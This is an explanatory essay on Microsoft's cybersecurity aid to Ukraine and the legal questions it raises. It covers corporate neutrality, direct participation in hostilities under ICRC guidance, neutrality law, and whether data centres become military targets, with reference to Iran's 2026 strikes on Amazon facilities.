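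The claim about offence fits what is publicly known. All the measures in the June report detect attacks, block them or keep data out of their reach. But Microsoft was relying on its own broad reading of the Accord, since helping a government to hack a Russian military unit would not obviously break a promise about "innocent citizens and enterprises". The signatories have since moved closer to that reading, and a more recent Cybersecurity Tech Accord statement describes a firm "no offense" principle for companies. The statement also accepts that governments may lawfully disrupt hackers with some "private-sector technical assistance", which blurs the line between defence and offence.

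Burt's comparison with other customers is accurate for the type of work, since Microsoft writes signatures and hosts data for organisations all over the world. But it does not normally do this free for a whole government, or switch on a security feature across a country. Smith himself called switching on the feature "a wartime innovation", which suggests that he did not see it as usual work.

The two descriptions also suited different audiences, since "front line" impresses customers and politicians, while "no different" reassures anyone worried about Russian retaliation. Mauro Vignati, an adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Zetter that companies should publicly explain what kind of help they are giving, so that nobody mistakes them for participants. Microsoft did explain much of its work, but Smith's talk of shells and front lines made that mistake easier to make.

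### Taking a side

A company may be able to openly support one side in a war and still have a civilian, defensive role. The best argument for this is that its role depends on what it does, not on whom it hopes will win. A firefighter in Kyiv may want Ukraine to win and is still only putting out fires. Calling an invasion unlawful harms nobody, and most governments at the United Nations condemned this one. In 2017, Smith promised to protect customers and not attack them, but he never promised to stay silent about who was in the right. The Accord's signatories also agreed to protect customers from attackers with geopolitical motives.

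However, Smith had asked for more than good behaviour in 2017, when he wanted every government, "regardless of its policies or politics", to be able to trust the industry's technology. The Red Cross stays neutral largely so that both sides will let it in. Russia has little reason to trust a company that coordinates closely with its opponents, shares intelligence with NATO and describes itself as part of an alliance defending Ukraine. The medics in Smith's other comparison would also treat the wounded of both armies, whereas Microsoft offered Russia nothing like the help it gave Ukraine.

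It seems Microsoft could take a side and keep its work defensive, but could not also remain a digital Switzerland. Microsoft was probably right to give up neutrality when one country had invaded another. But Smith never really explained the change. In London he presented the Digital Geneva Convention and the Accord as principles that the war had tested sooner than he expected, and did not mention that neutrality had been one of them.

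Some of Ukraine's supporters thought Microsoft had not sided with Ukraine firmly enough. B4Ukraine, a coalition of Ukrainian and international civil society groups, wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on 11 April 2023. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s business operations in Russia* (2023) called the cybersecurity aid "commendable" but objected that Microsoft was still fulfilling existing contracts with Russian customers. It also cited Russian media reports that Microsoft had let Russians download Windows and its updates again by December 2022, after blocking the downloads in September.

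The letter was a request for urgent talks, not a formal legal complaint. Its strongest point was that Russian mobilisation law requires companies operating in the country to help deliver call-up papers and to provide buildings, transport and information for the war effort. A company that stayed in Russia could therefore end up helping both armies. The coalition also cited a fine of more than $3 million for breaching American sanctions, but the sales dated from 2016 and 2017.

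The complaint about updates is harder to judge. Updates keep Russian businesses running, and those businesses pay taxes that help fund the war. But updates also fix security flaws, and in 2017 Smith wanted companies to offer patches to all users, "regardless of the attackers and their motives". If the reports were right, B4Ukraine was criticising Microsoft for one of the few ways in which it still acted like a digital Switzerland.

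### The same words in 2025

Smith later repeated his phrase from the first week of the war in a case unrelated to Ukraine. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which works in military intelligence. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms forbid this kind of use and hired a law firm to investigate.

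On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company", he wrote, adding that every company decides what to offer its customers. The same idea had been a reason to work closely with governments in 2022, but now it was a reason Microsoft could refuse one. Smith took no position on the war in Gaza and based the decision on privacy and the company's terms. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, which is closer to the 2017 position than anything he wrote about Ukraine.

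The Israeli case also shows a limit to the "defensive only" assurance. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, and he thanked the Guardian for information the company could not access itself. Microsoft's free services for Ukraine also cover the military. The company can promise that its own employees do only defensive work, but if it respects Ukraine's privacy in the same way, it can't be sure what the Ukrainian military does with Microsoft's cloud.

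## Did the support make Microsoft or the United States a participant in the war?

Microsoft's known work probably did not make its employees participants in the fighting or the United States a party to the conflict. The company's data centres are more exposed, because a building that stores useful military data can be a lawful target even if everyone who works there is a protected civilian.

The answer depends on which legal test is applied. A party to the conflict is a state or organised armed group that is itself fighting. Microsoft is neither, so it cannot become a party however much it helps Ukraine. An employee who directly participated in hostilities could still lose a civilian's protection from attack, and a data centre could lose its protection if it became a military objective. The United States could become a party by fighting Russia, or by having a company do so on its instructions.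 It could also breach neutrality law, which sets the duties of states that stay out of a war, without becoming a party.

Jonathan Horowitz, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives his personal view of the law in Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War*. He writes that technology workers and their companies' property are civilian and lose their protection from attack only in exceptional cases. But he warns that if an engineer or a building does lose protection, international humanitarian law may allow the enemy to respond with missiles as well as cyberattacks.

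Horowitz's analysis covers people and property inside a country at war. An engineer in Redmond has further protection, because Russia could not lawfully use force on American territory without authorisation from the UN Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence.

### When does helping become fighting?

Treaty law does not define direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC published guidance in 2009 that most lawyers use as a starting point, though it does not bind states. Under the guidance, a civilian's act must meet three conditions:

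- It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects (threshold of harm).
- It must cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated military operation that does (direct causation).
- Its purpose must be to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another (belligerent nexus).

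The guidance sets no minimum amount of military harm, and defensive acts can cause such harm. Its examples include disrupting the enemy's communications and clearing mines the enemy has laid. Microsoft's assurance that it did only defensive work therefore does not settle whether it participated in the war.

The requirement of direct causation is much harder to meet. The ICRC treats feeding an army, financing it and even making its ammunition as indirect, because these activities build up the capacity to do harm but do not themselves cause it. They remain indirect even if the army could not fight without them.

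The signature that Microsoft wrote for the FoxBlade wiper helped block an operation that the company traces to Russian military intelligence. If the wiper was heading for a military network, stopping it might well count as military harm, much like clearing a mine. Causation is debatable, since the signature stops the wiper automatically once a computer has it. But writing the signature very likely fails the belligerent nexus test, because Microsoft writes signatures to protect all Defender users, whoever the attacker is, and this one would work the same way in any country. The argument against participation is even stronger when the target is a civilian body such as a bank, because defending civilians from an unlawful attack is not participation in hostilities.

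Switching on controlled folder access across the Ukrainian government is a closer case. Microsoft did this for one side in the war, with that side's special legal permission, so it is easier to argue that the purpose was to help Ukraine against Russia. The help still looks indirect, because the feature protects a computer against attacks in general. The answer might be different if Microsoft's engineers had worked inside a military network during an offensive and fought off a particular Russian operation to keep the offensive going, but the public accounts describe nothing like that.

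Storing military data is a service, and the ICRC counts supplying an army with services such as electricity as indirect participation in hostilities. In its example, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly participating directly, while one who drives it from a factory to a port is not, although the truck remains a lawful target. Staff at a data centre full of military files are in much the same position as the driver going to the port. Russia cannot lawfully target them, but the data centre itself may be a lawful target.

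Suppose a Microsoft analyst found a server that Russian military hackers were using and gave its location to Ukrainian forces so that they could destroy it. This would probably meet all three conditions, though there is no public evidence that Microsoft has done it. The ICRC lists sending targeting information as an act that reaches the threshold of harm, and treats passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as an integral part of their operation. Its experts discussed an attack that relied on a woman who fired no weapon but kept peeking into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers their positions.

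Giving the same server address to a Ukrainian bank so it could block traffic from the hackers would be ordinary security work. The law treats targeting intelligence more strictly because of its role in a specific attack, not because the information is secret or comes from a technology company.

### The disagreement among experts

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of international law at West Point, takes the broadest view of the risk. He told Zetter that protecting Ukraine's banks was not an issue but that defending its military networks could be, because that directly helps Ukraine sustain the war. He thought Russia could use anything that supported Ukraine's "war-sustaining efforts" to justify an attack.

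The ICRC's guidance uses almost the same term but reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats war-sustaining activities, such as growing food and handling money, as indirect participation, because otherwise much of a country's population would lose its protection from attack. This is a strong objection to Schmitt's standard if he meant it as a test of who may be attacked. But he also said that each employee's work needs separate assessment, and he was partly describing what Russia might argue. A company's lawyers would be right to take that argument seriously even if they thought it was wrong.

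Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, told Zetter that removing Russian malware helps Ukraine's war effort but does not reach the threshold of an attack. He also considers it acceptable to tell Ukraine about Russian hacking, but not to knowingly give it coordinates for a strike.

The security specialist Matt Tait replied to Zetter's article with *No, Tech Companies and Cybersecurity Firms Aren't Close to Becoming Direct Participants*, published in Pwn All The Things. He argued that ordinary security work falls far short of the threshold of harm, even on military networks. He compared it with the work of American contractors who build and ship rocket launchers for Ukraine. Their work plainly contributes to military harm, but they keep their protection because their contribution is indirect.

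Gill and Tait are probably right about ordinary security work, but their reasoning about harm is less convincing. The ICRC does not require military harm to be violent, and if clearing a mine counts, stopping a military hacking operation could too. The comparison with rocket launchers is the better argument because it relies on causation. A company could safely defend anything if defensive work never reached the threshold of harm, but if its employees' protection depends on causation, they should be much more careful about defending a military unit's network in the middle of an operation.

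### Could Microsoft cost the United States its neutrality?

The law of neutrality binds governments, so Microsoft cannot breach it. Schmitt argues that the United States can breach it by letting Microsoft help Ukraine's war effort from American territory. In that case, he told Zetter, Russia would have a legal right to stop the help. He added that Russia would struggle to justify retaliation as self-defence, because it is the aggressor.

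Supporters of "qualified neutrality" reply that a neutral state may help the victim of aggression, even with weapons, as long as it does not join the fighting. Gill traces this idea to at least the Second World War, when the United States supplied Britain more than a year before entering the war. If the American government may send Ukraine rocket launchers, it may presumably also let Microsoft send security software.

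The weak point of qualified neutrality is that states may disagree about who decides which state is the aggressor. On the usual understanding, the Security Council has to name the aggressor and call for action, and Russia can veto that. Six days after the invasion, the UN General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, but its resolution was not binding. A lawyer who rejects qualified neutrality for this reason would conclude that the United States had breached its neutrality anyway, by sending weapons. Microsoft's help adds very little to the case against the United States, whether or not one accepts qualified neutrality.

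Even a breach would not turn the United States into a party to the conflict. The American government's own conduct matters much more to that question than Microsoft's. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2022 that the United States had carried out offensive cyber operations in support of Ukraine, though he did not say what they involved. American officials also reportedly told Ukraine where to find the Russian warship Moskva, which sank in April that year. They said they had not known Ukraine would use the information to attack it.

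Tait adds that if an American company attacked Russia, the United States could protect its neutrality by using American criminal law to stop the company. Russia would have a credible complaint only if the American government was unwilling or unable to do so.

### Data centres as targets

A data centre is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A contract with an army does not by itself meet this test. The test applies to particular buildings and equipment, so one qualifying data centre would not make all of Microsoft's property a military objective.

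Ukraine's armed forces very probably use Microsoft's cloud, since the free storage that Ostiller reported in 2023 covers them, but what they use it for is unclear. Microsoft's June 2022 report mentions "civil and military operations", but these may have run partly on other companies' servers. By June 2026 Fedorov was defence minister, and in Microsoft's announcement of further aid he thanked the company for cloud infrastructure that supported "essential government and security operations".

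Fedorov's change of job makes the last remark more suggestive, but "security" could mean the police or cybersecurity. The kind of data the military stores also matters a great deal, because a live map of Russian positions clearly contributes to military action, while an archive of old pension records probably does not.

Ukraine does run such a map in a foreign cloud. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes Delta, a battlefield management system that keeps all its data on servers abroad, where Russian strikes on Ukraine cannot reach them. Soldiers add more than 600,000 enemy objects to Delta's map each month, and drone operators use the system to plan about 106,000 missions. A data centre that runs Delta would very likely pass the test. But CSIS does not name the company that hosts Delta, so its account does not show that Ukraine keeps such a map in Microsoft's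 cloud.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* argues that destroying one of several copies of military data still gives an attacker a definite but limited military advantage. The opposite view is also reasonable, because if another copy takes over without interruption, the attacker may gain no definite advantage, and the building would then not be a military objective.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a building, even one that is a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this to a data centre that holds both military and civilian data. According to Just Security's analysis, the United States and Israel would treat an indivisible building as entirely military and ignore damage to the civilian servers inside, while the ICRC would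 count that damage. Under both approaches, foreseeable deaths would count, such as those caused by a hospital losing its systems, but mere inconvenience would not.

An attacker must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. If Russia could delete the Ukrainian military's files by hacking into its accounts, the ICRC's approach might require Russia to do that instead of bombing the building. Tait thinks such an operation would probably be lawful, but that releasing data-wiping malware across a whole cloud service would be very hard to justify because of the harm to all the other customers.

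This is why the ICRC advises technology companies to separate their military services from their civilian ones, as The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts* reports. Governments at war have a similar duty to take practicable steps to protect their civilians. South Korea, for example, set up a separate data centre for defence, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services.

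Separating military data from civilian data is harder in a public cloud, where customers share machines. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a paper by law firm partners and counsel, points out that cloud companies may separate the two with software while keeping both on the same equipment. That stops one customer from reading another's files, but it would not protect civilian data from a missile strike on the equipment. It is unclear whether Microsoft keeps Ukrainian military data on separate machines. If it does not, its other customers in the European countries that host the data are also at risk.

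### Iran's strikes on Amazon

In March 2026 Iran probably became the first state to bomb a commercial data centre in wartime. Its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. Just Security's analysis dates the first strikes to 1 March, and Hickey and colleagues date them to 2 March. Banking and food delivery apps stopped working for people in the Emirates, and Amazon's data centres there had not fully recovered by 11 March.

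Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the data centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Iranian state television said the purpose of the attack was to identify what role the centres played. As Just Security points out, an attacker has to establish that role before attacking. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

There is no public evidence that any military was using these data centres. Just Security's analysis notes that American rules normally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises. It concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no military use, but that too little is known for a final judgment. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, goes further and calls the strikes likely war crimes. It argues that the strikes might have been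 unlawful even if a military was using the centres, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful. It is harder to say whether they were war crimes, because that also depends on what Iran's commanders knew and intended.

According to Hickey and colleagues, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, and Iranian news agencies later listed dozens of technology facilities in the region as suitable targets.

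The same tests would apply to a Russian attack on a data centre holding Ukrainian data, and the Gulf strikes show that an attacker may act on little more than suspicion. But Iran had begun firing on the Emirates and Bahrain the day before the earliest date for the Amazon strikes, so it was already at war with both countries. Russia is not at war with the European states that host Ukraine's data. Bombing a data centre in one of them would start a new war, and if the country belonged to NATO, the whole alliance might respond. Storing the data abroad therefore protects it more than its civilian status does. It protects the data much less against hackers, who can attack a server in another country without openly starting a war.

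### What has Russia said?

Russia's foreign ministry responded to the June 2022 report within a month. In TASS's *Microsoft executing Pentagon’s order to strip Ukraine of digital sovereignty*, Deputy Foreign Minister Oleg Syromolotov claims that Microsoft was taking control of Ukraine's information infrastructure on orders from the Pentagon and American intelligence. He cites the company's remote access to Ukrainian networks and its map of unpatched devices, which he says the Americans could exploit. He also suggests Microsoft was behind Ukraine's "IT army", a group that boasts of attacks on Russian servers.

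If Microsoft had run attacks on the Pentagon's orders, the legal answer would change for its employees and possibly for the United States, but Syromolotov offered no evidence that it had. Remote access and a list of weak points could help an attacker, but a defender needs them too, and the devices were Ukrainian.

Another deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Galuzin, said in TASS's *Microsoft 'aligns' itself with US political policy by helping Ukraine* that Microsoft was helping Kyiv "under the pretext of fortifying its cyberdefense" and had acted to Russia's detriment. Neither official called Microsoft a party to the conflict or a lawful target.

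Russia has been more threatening about commercial satellites. In October 2022 the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike", according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022). He called the use of such satellites "indirect involvement" in the war, according to *Russia says private satellites could become 'legitimate target' during wartime*. Under the ICRC's guidance, indirect involvement would leave a satellite company's staff protected, but a satellite that guides Ukrainian weapons could still be a military objective. A data centre that supports military operations could be one for the same reason, so Vorontsov's focus on space is little reassurance for Microsoft. DW reported that the White House spokesman John Kirby promised a response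 to "any attack on US infrastructure", which covered both satellites and data centres.
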